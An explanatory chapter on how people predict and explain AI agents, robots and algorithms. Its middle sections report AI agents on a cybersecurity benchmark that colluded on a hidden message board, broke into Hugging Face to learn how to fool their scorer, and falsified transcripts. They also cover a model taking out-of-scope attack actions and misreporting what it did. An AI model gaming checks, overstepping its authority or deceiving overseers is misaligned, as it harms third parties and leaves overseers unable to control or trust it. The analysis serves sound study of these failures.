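Suppose a user types "clear out my old files" and leaves the agent to it. The request leaves at least four questions open:

| Question | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| Which files are old? | those nobody has changed for a year; those nobody has opened for a year; those with a newer version |
| Which files are hers? | everything in her own folders; that plus whatever she created in shared folders |
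| What may the agent do with them? | move them to the trash; archive them; delete them permanently |
| When should it stop? | after going through every folder once; as soon as the disk has enough free space |

These give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations, and the request fits all of them. The oven's table had only eight rows, each with exactly one correct action. Here the user probably has one or two combinations in mind, and the differences matter. A birth certificate scan she has not changed in ten years is old on the first reading but not on the third.

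More questions come up once the agent starts. If a file won't delete because another program is using it, the agent could skip the file, ask the user, close the other program or look for a way around the lock. The user probably hasn't thought about this, so she has no intention for the agent to follow.

Developers can settle some of these questions in advance. They can write "ask before deleting anything" in the system prompt, which makes the agent more likely to ask. Or they can write a check into the surrounding program that holds every delete command until the user clicks a button. The check works like the oven's door switch and doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. However, it covers only the commands its author thought of, so an agent could still destroy a file's contents by saving a blank document over it.

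### Why the same request can lead to different actions

A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it might write next, and the program usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose that after listing the user's folders, an agent has a 60% chance of asking her what "old" means, a 30% chance of moving files to the trash and a 10% chance of deleting them. Three users with identical computers could make the same request and see three different actions.

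Small differences add up over a long task. If the most likely action has a 95% chance at each of 20 steps, the agent will take the most likely action every time in about 36% of runs (0.95^20). Once two runs differ, the agent is continuing from different text in each, so the runs may diverge further.

An agent can still be strictly deterministic if the random numbers count as part of its input. A developer who had stored them, along with the model and the full text, could in principle replay the run, but a user has none of these. Developers can also set the program to always choose the most likely text. Even then, two runs may differ because a file has changed, a website has returned something new, or the computer has rounded its calculations slightly differently.

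A few test runs are weak evidence of what an agent will do next. If an agent permanently deletes files without asking in 1% of runs, someone who tests it 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it do so.

### How users picture a long task

Some experienced users deal with these gaps by writing much longer requests. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The briefs for colleagues gave a goal and left the person to find a way there, while those for the AI set out step-by-step instructions, approved sources and compulsory check-ins.

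One participant gave the AI everything in the human brief, then added a long note telling it to report at least once a day, ask whenever it was uncertain and never make assumptions. The participant expected that an AI system would otherwise "just steamroll right ahead".

Participants tended to picture the AI as following instructions literally and missing their intent. They also thought it would keep going unless something made it stop. They valued not having to motivate it or look after its feelings, as they would with a person, but they wanted it to question unclear goals before starting.

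The participants never ran their briefs, so the study shows what they expected from an AI system but not whether the extra instructions worked. Less experienced users may also write much shorter requests and expect the agent to fill in the rest sensibly.

A user can also be right about an instruction but wrong about which software follows it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, give the example of .gitignore, a file that lists what version-control software should leave out of a project's shared history. A programmer may assume that a coding agent cannot read the listed files. If she is wrong, the agent could send passwords or other sensitive data to the company that runs the model.

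### Grok's changed system prompt

Sometimes a written instruction does explain what a language model did. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X.

xAI blamed the system prompt. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company wrote that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI described as a violation of its policies and values.

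If xAI's account is right, "it did what it was told" explains Grok's replies well. Users were baffled because they couldn't see the system prompt, much as a pilot who misses a mode change can be surprised by the aircraft. The replies made sense once users knew about the instruction, and xAI could stop the replies by removing it. xAI's statement did not quote the instruction, so outsiders could not tell whether Grok had been told to raise the subject everywhere or had applied the instruction more widely than its author meant.

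The explanation also did not establish who had intended the behaviour. xAI did not disclose who had made the change, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the person had bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

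xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change. This gives outsiders a way to check such explanations, provided that the published prompt is the one in use. They would still need to work out whether a particular reply came from the prompt at all. When Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was responsible. Without an answer, the reply could have come from that instruction, from another one or from the model's training.

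### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking the company.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified weakness and retrieve some data, the "flag", to prove it had succeeded. Its instructions made clear that it should use only that weakness and would fail if it used any other method.

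Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

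OpenAI's first account was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the tasks, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by finding out how the automated scorer worked. It reconstructed the agents' reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete with the specified weakness. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the targets.
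2. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the message board they had found a way to work out the flag without doing the task.
3. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.
4. They therefore looked for information that might help them fool the scorer, and hoped to find some at Hugging Face.

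As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents were wrong about the scorer and could have received full marks by submitting the flag they already had. Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the task, and expected the agents to cheat, would have predicted that they would submit that flag and stop. The agents' actions depended on what they believed about the scorer, just as a driverless car's actions depend on its software's estimate of the street. Their mistake was reasonable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed out that ExploitGym's published code does penalise answers obtained in an unintended way.

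### The evidence about motive

METR had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and chain of thought. To study motive, it had AI models analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
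| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents had between three and four reasons on average, so the table alone doesn't show which mattered most. When the AI analysts had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and it did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The evidence therefore supports correcting OpenAI's first account more than it supports ranking the motives precisely.

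What the agents wrote is more direct evidence that they did not mistake the break-in for part of their task. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found no agent that concluded the hacking was an intended part of the task, although it looked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to get in. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

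The agents discussed the restriction in their instructions at length and worked hard to get around it. The professionals who pictured AI as carrying out instructions literally would have expected the restriction to hold. The warning that other methods would fail even helps explain the break-in, because it gave the agents a reason to make their cheating look legitimate.

Once an agent found the message board, its input also included requests and assignments written by other agents. METR thought that some of the 700 agents may have treated these as instructions. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigation did not cover the question.

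### How far to trust METR's account

METR wrote that it was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR relied on AI models to read them, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

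The records were also imperfect. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. METR found no larger falsifications but could not rule them out. It estimated that its records covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Even a complete transcript would not show how reliably a chain of thought reflects what led to an action.

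METR could not use the main model, which had powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal research prototype not intended for release, and OpenAI restricted access to it after the incident. METR therefore could not rerun the agents under different conditions, such as with only solvable tasks or no message board. Those reruns would have been a much stronger test of METR's explanation than reading the agents' reasons.

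OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover, and it could remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour. Some commenters on LessWrong objected that such an investigation should not be called independent. METR addressed part of this concern in the report, stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

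Even with these limits, explaining the agents' behaviour took three researchers, more than a thousand transcripts and roughly $400,000 of computing. Grok's behaviour could be explained in one paragraph because it could be traced to an instruction.

### What a behaviour specification shows

Outsiders can compare an agent's actions with its behaviour specification. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so a developer's instructions normally override a user's, and text in a web page or tool result has no authority of its own. Under the spec, agents should also stay within a scope the user has agreed to and limit side effects.

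In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It relies more on explaining reasons than on fixed rules, although it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Under it, Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In the file-clearing example, deleting the birth certificate because of its date would be too literal, and reorganising the user's whole disk would be too liberal.

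Either document would give the user good grounds for complaint if an agent permanently deleted files from a shared folder without asking. She could argue that the developer had not intended this and that the agent had in some sense malfunctioned, even though the computer had carried out every calculation correctly. But neither document specifies one of the 36 combinations, and she cannot tell from a developer's published intentions what the agent will do on her computer. Those intentions may not apply to every model the developer runs. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for the models in its products, and the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was not one of them.

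In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested whether 16 models from six developers followed more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. They used AI models as judges, including the developers' own, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's judge.

Some of the mismatch between instructions and behaviour comes from the documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests that forced a choice between two values, and the answers differed significantly on more than 70,000 of them. They argued that such disagreement often pointed to contradictions or gaps in the specifications. If two principles conflict and the document does not rank them, even a model that followed it perfectly could favour either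 one.

These tests mostly concern answers in conversation. For agents, it matters more whether they stay within the limits of a task. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded from chains of thought that models which cheated on its tests were aware that users did not want this. More detailed instructions are unlikely to be enough to prevent such cheating, because the models already understood what the users wanted.

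In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. In some runs it did so even after AISI explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes noted that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

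AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and acknowledged that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

### Ability and staying within scope

The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% could have two different causes, because an agent only completes an attack if it attempts one and succeeds:

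completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs. If the older model succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and the newer one in 73%, they would succeed in 6.3% and 29.2% of all runs. The newer model would be better at carrying out attacks but no more likely to try them. If both models instead succeeded in the same share of their attempts, the newer one would have to try more than four times as often to produce the same results. Distinguishing these cases requires counting attempts as well as successes.

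OpenAI tests whether a model obeys restrictions separately from what it is capable of doing. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra puts "Obeying Restrictions" under alignment, with tests of whether the model respects warnings, and assesses capabilities in another chapter.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It could continue a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

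Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in reducing what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, but one that always finds a way past obstacles will sometimes get past one that someone put there deliberately. When the file-clearing agent meets a locked file, skipping it could count as laziness and forcing it open could count as exceeding its authority, and the request doesn't specify which is worse.

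Inaccurate reporting by the agent makes this harder for users to discover. Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. A user who returns after an hour may have only the agent's summary to rely on. If the summary mentions 200 files in the trash but omits three that the agent deleted from a shared folder, she has no reason to look for them.

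In November 2026, OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. This claim is about the finished work, and an agent can follow every direction about a spreadsheet's layout but still fill it with figures from a database it had no permission to open.

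## How people predict and explain machines

A user who receives only an agent's summary has to judge the agent by that summary and whatever else she notices. People are in much the same position with most machines. They haven't seen the program, the training data or the log, so they watch what the machine does, form an idea of how it works, and use that idea to guess what it will do next. Researchers have tested how accurate these guesses are and have also studied how people explain a machine's behaviour. Prediction and explanation are separate matters, because someone can predict a machine correctly from a wrong idea of how it works.

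### Guessing how a feed ranks posts

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact*, asked 1,250 people to predict how social media algorithms rank posts. Each person saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X ordered by one of 25 algorithms, with posts the algorithm ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. Participants could see each post's text, date, likes, views, replies and retweets, but nobody told them what the algorithm was.

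They then looked at new pairs of posts and chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher. In a practice round they learned after each answer whether it was right, but in the final test they did not. Someone guessing at random would get half the answers right.

Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three criteria, and only then:

- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes easily to mind in that setting. People expect likes to matter in a feed, but few think of commas.
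- It is compact, meaning that it follows one idea, or several that people already treat as one. Many people think of likes, retweets and views together as "engagement".
- It is aligned, meaning that it applies the idea as the person would. Someone who realises that a feed puts polite posts first will still guess wrong if her view of what is polite differs from the algorithm's.

Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time for the other 20. Their accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the other 20, so the two groups did not overlap. Meeting only one or two of the criteria made no significant difference.

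| What the feed put first | How it worked | Criterion it failed | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | a count | none | at least 79.6% |
| Posts that present their content as fact | a rating by the language model GPT-4o | none | at least 79.6% |
| Posts in which commas make up most of the punctuation | a count | available | about 60% at most |
| Well-written or badly written posts, depending on whether a post had more likes than the median | a rating by GPT-4o and a count | compact | about 60% at most |
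| Posts that present their content as fact, with random errors added | a rating by GPT-4o and noise | aligned | about 60% at most |

People predicted GPT-4o's ratings of factual framing much better than they predicted the comma count, even though a programmer could write the comma rule in a line or two and nobody could work through GPT-4o's calculations by hand. Knowing how complicated a machine is inside is therefore little help in judging how well people will predict it. Their accuracy here depended on whether the machine's behaviour matched an idea they already had.

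The task was easier than real life in some ways. Each pair combined posts from opposite ends of the ranking, so participants never had to compare two posts that were ranked close together. All the posts were about politics, which probably made differences in tone easier to spot. The task was also harder in that participants had about 20 minutes with a feed, when people normally have weeks or months. Participants were all native English speakers in the United States who take online studies for pay.

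The 54% is also not an estimate of how well people predict the feeds on their phones. Popowski and colleagues tested few ranking methods that platforms use and none that adapt to the individual user. They decided themselves which criteria each algorithm met, and they deliberately made some of the algorithms that failed the criteria strange. One ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their like and view counts.

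### Predicting well from a wrong idea

Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Working this out was evidently much harder than using it to make predictions. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave a description that closely or completely matched the truth, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three criteria. Participants who had it exactly right averaged 97.5% on the predictions, and those who had it completely wrong averaged 55%.

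People who could not work out what determined the ranking tended to explain it with familiar features. Among participants whose feed ignored engagement, 44% thought that likes, replies or similar counts affected the ranking. More than 50 participants described adding features to their explanation after getting practice questions wrong. They often listed features such as views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, without saying how these combined. Such a list is hard to disprove, because some combination of the features would fit almost any ranking.

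But about 8% of participants got at least 80% of the predictions right even though their description of the algorithm matched it weakly or not at all. One woman put the post with fewer words first and scored 87%, although her algorithm calculated a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others got almost perfect scores by ranking posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

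This can happen whenever a wrong idea and the real rule usually give the same answer. If someone applies her idea without slips, then:

accuracy = share of cases in which her idea and the real rule agree

The researchers had GPT-4o rank the feed by writing quality alone, but the less toxic post ranked higher in 85% of pairs. A participant who thought the feed was hiding abuse would therefore predict the order correctly about 85% of the time. Her mistake would show up only in the remaining pairs, such as those where a well-written insult ranked higher.

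For the feed ranked by likes, sorting the same pairs by retweets, replies or views gave the same order every time, so even a perfect score could not show which of the four counts the algorithm used. To find out, someone would have to change one count and leave the others alone, much as one can change a single entry in the oven's table. The difference matters to anyone who wants to influence the feed, because a company that bought retweets for its posts would not move them up a ranking that counted only likes.

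### Predicting a scripted robot

Unlike a feed, which makes one kind of choice, a robot takes a series of actions, each of which depends on where the last one left it. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied predictions of how simple agents move around a grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten programs for these agents. One agent moves left until it hits a wall and then right until it hits another, one sweeps the grid in a snake pattern, and one carries green blocks towards a corner.

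People who had not seen the programs watched three earlier runs and about 20 steps of a new run by the same agent, then predicted the agent's next five actions. Each agent had six possible actions, so random guesses would be right about 17% of the time.

Jha and colleagues compared these people with ROTE, a piece of software they had built to predict agents. ROTE asks a language model to write many short programs that could have produced the behaviour so far, then gives each one a weight:

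weight after watching ∝ weight before × probability of the observed actions under that program

The best version of ROTE correctly predicted about 52% of an agent's next ten actions. People did not do significantly better, although they had seen more of the agent and had to predict only five actions. The study was small and could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that people were well short of perfect, even at predicting deterministic handwritten programs that involved no learning.

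ROTE's formula also shows why watching an agent can fail to reveal its program. Two of the ten agents patrol the edge of the grid clockwise. One follows the wall. The other plans a route to each corner in turn and penalises stepping on coloured blocks, so it leaves the edge to go around them. If there are no blocks along the edge, both programs predict the same moves. Each new step then multiplies both weights by the same number, so watching more laps doesn't help the observer tell the programs apart.

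Suppose a block then appears on the edge, and the agent steps around it. If the observer allows a 10% chance that an agent departs from its program, split equally among the other five actions, this step has a probability of 90% under the planning program and 2% under the wall-following one. This single step multiplies the odds in favour of the planning program by 45. An observer can therefore learn more from one unusual situation than from hours of routine behaviour, but people watching a robot in the street usually cannot arrange one.

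In a related test, people played the agents on the grid, acting out the same ten scripts. Human observers were better than ROTE at predicting tasks with an obvious goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive ones, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". But the observers were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol, which need not involve a goal. The results still fit the view that people are especially good at predicting behaviour when they can see its purpose.

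Jha and colleagues also tested AutoToM, software that infers an agent's goals and beliefs before predicting its actions. It got at most 20% of the scripted agents' next ten actions right, hardly better than guessing. With two of the three language models it scored zero, which suggests that the software was not working properly in this setting, so the result is weak evidence against the approach.

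### What people expect of a language model

Several of the feed algorithms used GPT-4o to rate posts, and people predicted some of them much better than others. Accuracy was about 80% or more when the model rated factual framing or writing quality, but only slightly above 60% when it rated how much a post mentioned time, and no higher than about 60% when it rated how much a post had to do with winter. No single figure can therefore describe how well people predict a language model, even when the model is the same and only rates posts.

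Unlike these participants, people using a chatbot or an agent know the task, because they wrote the request. But they still have to guess how the model will interpret it. In Popowski and colleagues' terms, the idea behind a request such as "clear out my old files" is available but may not be aligned.

Users also have to decide how far success at one task carries over to another. If a colleague can solve difficult equations, it is reasonable to trust her to add up a restaurant bill. The same inference is riskier with a language model, because training may not give it the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as a person. The Hugging Face break-in showed that general beliefs about AI can also be wrong, in this case the belief that agents follow instructions literally.

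### Explaining a robot with goals or with mechanisms

When people explain what another person did, they usually mention goals, beliefs or character. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, tested whether people explain a robot's behaviour the same way. Ninety university students in Sweden looked at pictures of a character called Ellis doing eight things in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was on a seven-point scale, and how plausible they found seven possible causes.

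The ratings were very similar. Intentionality averaged 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. By the researchers' count, the students rated the causes alike in 46 of 58 comparisons, although seven causes and eight behaviours make only 56. Most of the differences concerned two causes, a conscious goal and what the questionnaire called a personality trait:

| What Ellis did | Goal, woman | Goal, robot | Personality, woman | Personality, robot |
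|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopped the floor | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Made a fantastic cake | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Burned the cake | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Broke a glass | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The students generally found personality a less plausible cause of the robot's behaviour than of the woman's. They found it somewhat more plausible that the robot had burned the cake or broken the glass because of a goal, though the ratings were still low. One possible reason for the difference is that people expect a machine to do what someone set it to do, so its accidents look more like part of a plan, but Thellman and colleagues did not test this. According to their paper's results section, the students rated three of the robot's four bad behaviours as less intentional than the woman's, but the discussion gives the opposite result.

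The seven causes did not include a program or a technical fault, which is a bigger problem for comparing goals with mechanisms. A student who thought the robot had burned the cake because of a programming error could at best choose "uncontrollable event" or another equally vague cause. The study shows that people can readily apply human explanations to a robot, but not that they prefer them.

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Under each story was a slider with a mechanical explanation at one end (0) and an explanation in terms of mental states at the other (100). In one story, which *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* uses as an example, iCub receives three coins and looks at them. The two explanations were that iCub was counting and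 that it thought it deserved more.

The average answer was 40.73, a slight preference for mechanical explanations. Scores for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so the same robot could seem mechanical in one scene and seem to have a mind in another. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations on average and 27 towards mental ones. These participants tended to choose the ends of the slider rather than the middle.

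The published scores suggest that the presence of another person may have mattered. The eleven stories that showed iCub with one other person averaged about 54, while the 21 that showed no one else, apart from a human arm in one of them, averaged about 35. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the presence of people did not explain the variation, but they used a different analysis. They looked for groups of stories that the same participants tended to score alike, which could miss a difference in averages. The presence of other people is still unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the stories and the wording of the explanations differed too, and the two stories with two other people averaged only about 29.

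The slider also has weaknesses as a measure. "iCub is counting" is supposed to be the mechanical explanation, but people count too. When 14 philosophy graduates rated an early version of the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle. The researchers then rewrote 15 of the pairs. The two kinds of explanation also may not be opposites, as *The Intentional Stance Test-2* acknowledges for a later version of the questionnaire. Someone might think iCub is looking for more coins because its program makes it do so, and the slider has no good place for that answer.

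Marchesi and colleagues tried making a version with a human actor, but participants found explanations such as "calibration of motors" very strange when applied to a human, so the researchers could not compare iCub with a person. Their study and the kitchen study therefore address different questions, and the averages from the two do not conflict.

Other evidence shows a larger gap between how people respond to humans and to machines. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which areas linked to reasoning about other minds became active when participants dealt with a human partner, but not with a robot or a computer program. In another study it describes, people ascribed intentions to humans significantly more often than to machines. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* reviews studies with economic games in which people cooperated less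 readily when they thought they were playing against a machine. People have time to reflect when they fill in a questionnaire about a picture, and their answers may differ from how they react to a machine in front of them.

### What an explanation reveals about the person giving it

Suppose two people watch a robot vacuum cleaner turn round in the middle of a room, and both say it wants to get back to its charger. One thinks the robot really has desires. The other uses "wants" as shorthand for a program that sends the robot back when its battery is low. Both will predict that it goes to the charger and be surprised if it starts on the next room.

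Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, discusses a reading of Dennett on which believing that a robot's mental states exist makes no difference to the "nature of the calculation" behind a prediction. Two people who ascribe the same mental states to a robot will, all else being equal, make the same predictions and give the same explanations, so nobody can tell from their explanations alone what they believe the robot is.

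Thellman and colleagues made a similar point with a cartoon. Viewers who don't believe Donald Duck exists still understand that he is angry with the chipmunks trying to steal his pancakes. Their students may likewise have rated the robot's goals without believing it had any. To find out, a researcher would have to ask a question that the two owners of the vacuum cleaner would answer differently, such as whether the robot minds being stuck under the sofa.

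People can explain a robot's behaviour by a goal without using a mental verb. "It turned left to avoid the chair" does this, just as "it turned left because it wanted to avoid the chair" does with one. De Graaf and Malle (2019) make a related claim in the title of their paper, *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*. Counting words like "wants" and "thinks" would therefore miss some goal-based explanations. Even a complete count would show only how people reason about the robot, and wouldn't answer Datteri's question about what they believe it to be.

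### When people do not know who is in control

Participants in an experiment usually know, or think they know, what they are looking at, but a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot may not know whether it is driving itself or someone in an office is steering it, or why it is there.

People's beliefs about a machine, including who controls it, affect how they respond to it, even if it behaves in exactly the same way. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* describes an experiment by Özdem and others in which participants interacted with a robotic character on a screen. Brain areas linked to reasoning about other minds were more active when participants believed a person was controlling the character than when they believed a program was. In another experiment, by Pfeiffer and others, participants judged how human an on-screen character was from where it looked, and rated it as more human when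 its gaze fitted the strategy the researchers had told them it was following.

Without such information, people can use the machine's shape and movements, and what they know about similar objects. The same review describes mobile trash cans that Yamaji and others built. The cans moved towards litter on the floor, then twisted and bowed. Children often put the litter in them, and the researchers concluded that the children had attributed an intention to the cans.

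The children may have taken the intentional stance, but they could have put litter in the trash can without it. They already knew what a trash can is for, and one standing next to litter is a fairly clear hint. In Dennett's terms, the design stance would have been enough. Schellen and Wykowska's review makes the related criticism that successful interaction is an indirect measure of the intentional stance and may be influenced by other factors. Some children may also have enjoyed putting litter in a trash can that bowed.

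Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch showed people an abstract robotic object, with no familiar purpose to serve as a clue, and varied how it moved. Some people still ascribed intentions to it. Expressive movement made them more likely to do so, but only when the object did something surprising. This is consistent with the idea that people look for intentions mainly when their first idea of a thing has failed. For example, people may not need to explain a robot moving along a pavement until it stops in front of someone.

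Surprise can also lead people to suspect a motive. In a study by Terada and Ito, a robot did something unexpected during a game that made it more likely to win, and some participants reported feeling deceived. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants had attributed an intention to the robot, because a person who feels deceived usually thinks the deception was deliberate.

Sometimes there is an intention behind a machine's movement, but it belongs to somebody else. Terada and others also asked people how they had understood a chair that moved by remote control. Anyone who said that the chair was trying to do something was partly right, because a person was choosing its movements, but wrong to attribute that person's goal to the chair. Bystanders in Austin could have made a similar mistake about the Waymo car that passed a school bus after receiving a remote worker's answer.

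People asked afterwards which stance they took must know Dennett's terms and remember accurately how they were thinking, and people are often poor judges of their own reasoning. Behaviour such as putting litter in a can is easier to record, but it can have several explanations. Neither method alone can establish what a bystander thought the machine was doing.

### When a goal-based explanation misleads

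An explanation in terms of goals can be literally true of a machine. The patrolling agent that plans a route to each corner stores those corners in its program and compares routes before moving. "It went around the block to get to the corner" describes the cause of its movement accurately, though not completely. The agent that follows the wall stores no destination, so the same sentence would be false of it, even if its path led to that corner. A goal-based explanation can therefore be true of one machine and false of another that moves identically, depending on how each works.

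A false explanation does little harm as long as it leads to the right predictions. It leads to wrong ones when circumstances change and the assumed goal no longer points to the same action as the real cause, as happened with the CoinRun agent when researchers moved the coin. An observer's long record of correct predictions in training would not have prevented this error, because they all came from levels where going for the coin and going to the end were the same thing.

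Goal-based explanations are also unreliable when a machine malfunctions. The Cruise car in San Francisco finally stopped because of a mismatch between its wheels. Someone who believed it stopped to protect the woman underneath it would expect these cars to stop whenever a person was trapped, and it would be dangerous to rely on that.

Mechanical explanations can be as wrong or uninformative as explanations that refer to mental states. "Its sensors missed her" sounds more sober than "it didn't care", but the sensors on the Uber car in Tempe had detected the pedestrian. "It was only running its program" is true of any working computer, so it can't be used to predict any particular behaviour. METR's account of the agents that attacked Hugging Face describes what they believed about the scorer and what they hoped to find. METR was not certain of this account, but it is more informative than a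 description of the agents' calculations would be.

How much accuracy an observer needs depends on what she wants to do. Popowski and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a social media feed for entertainment. A rough idea that the feed favours popular posts and pushes inappropriate ones down may be enough for her. Someone who writes about his past self-harm, hoping to find others who are recovering, needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate. The rough idea could correctly predict almost every post in both their feeds and still be wrong about the only posts he cares about.

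## Ways to make machines easier to read

People watching a machine often form a wrong idea of how it works, because its ordinary behaviour fits several explanations equally well. Designers can give them more evidence. Researchers have tested robots whose movements show where they are going, screens that display a robot's decisions as it makes them, and language models that write out their reasoning.

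### Movement that shows the goal

Suppose two cups stand close together on a table and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. The direct paths to the two cups start in almost the same direction, so a person working beside the robot can't tell at first which cup it is reaching for. If the arm swings out to the right, she can tell sooner, although the path is longer.

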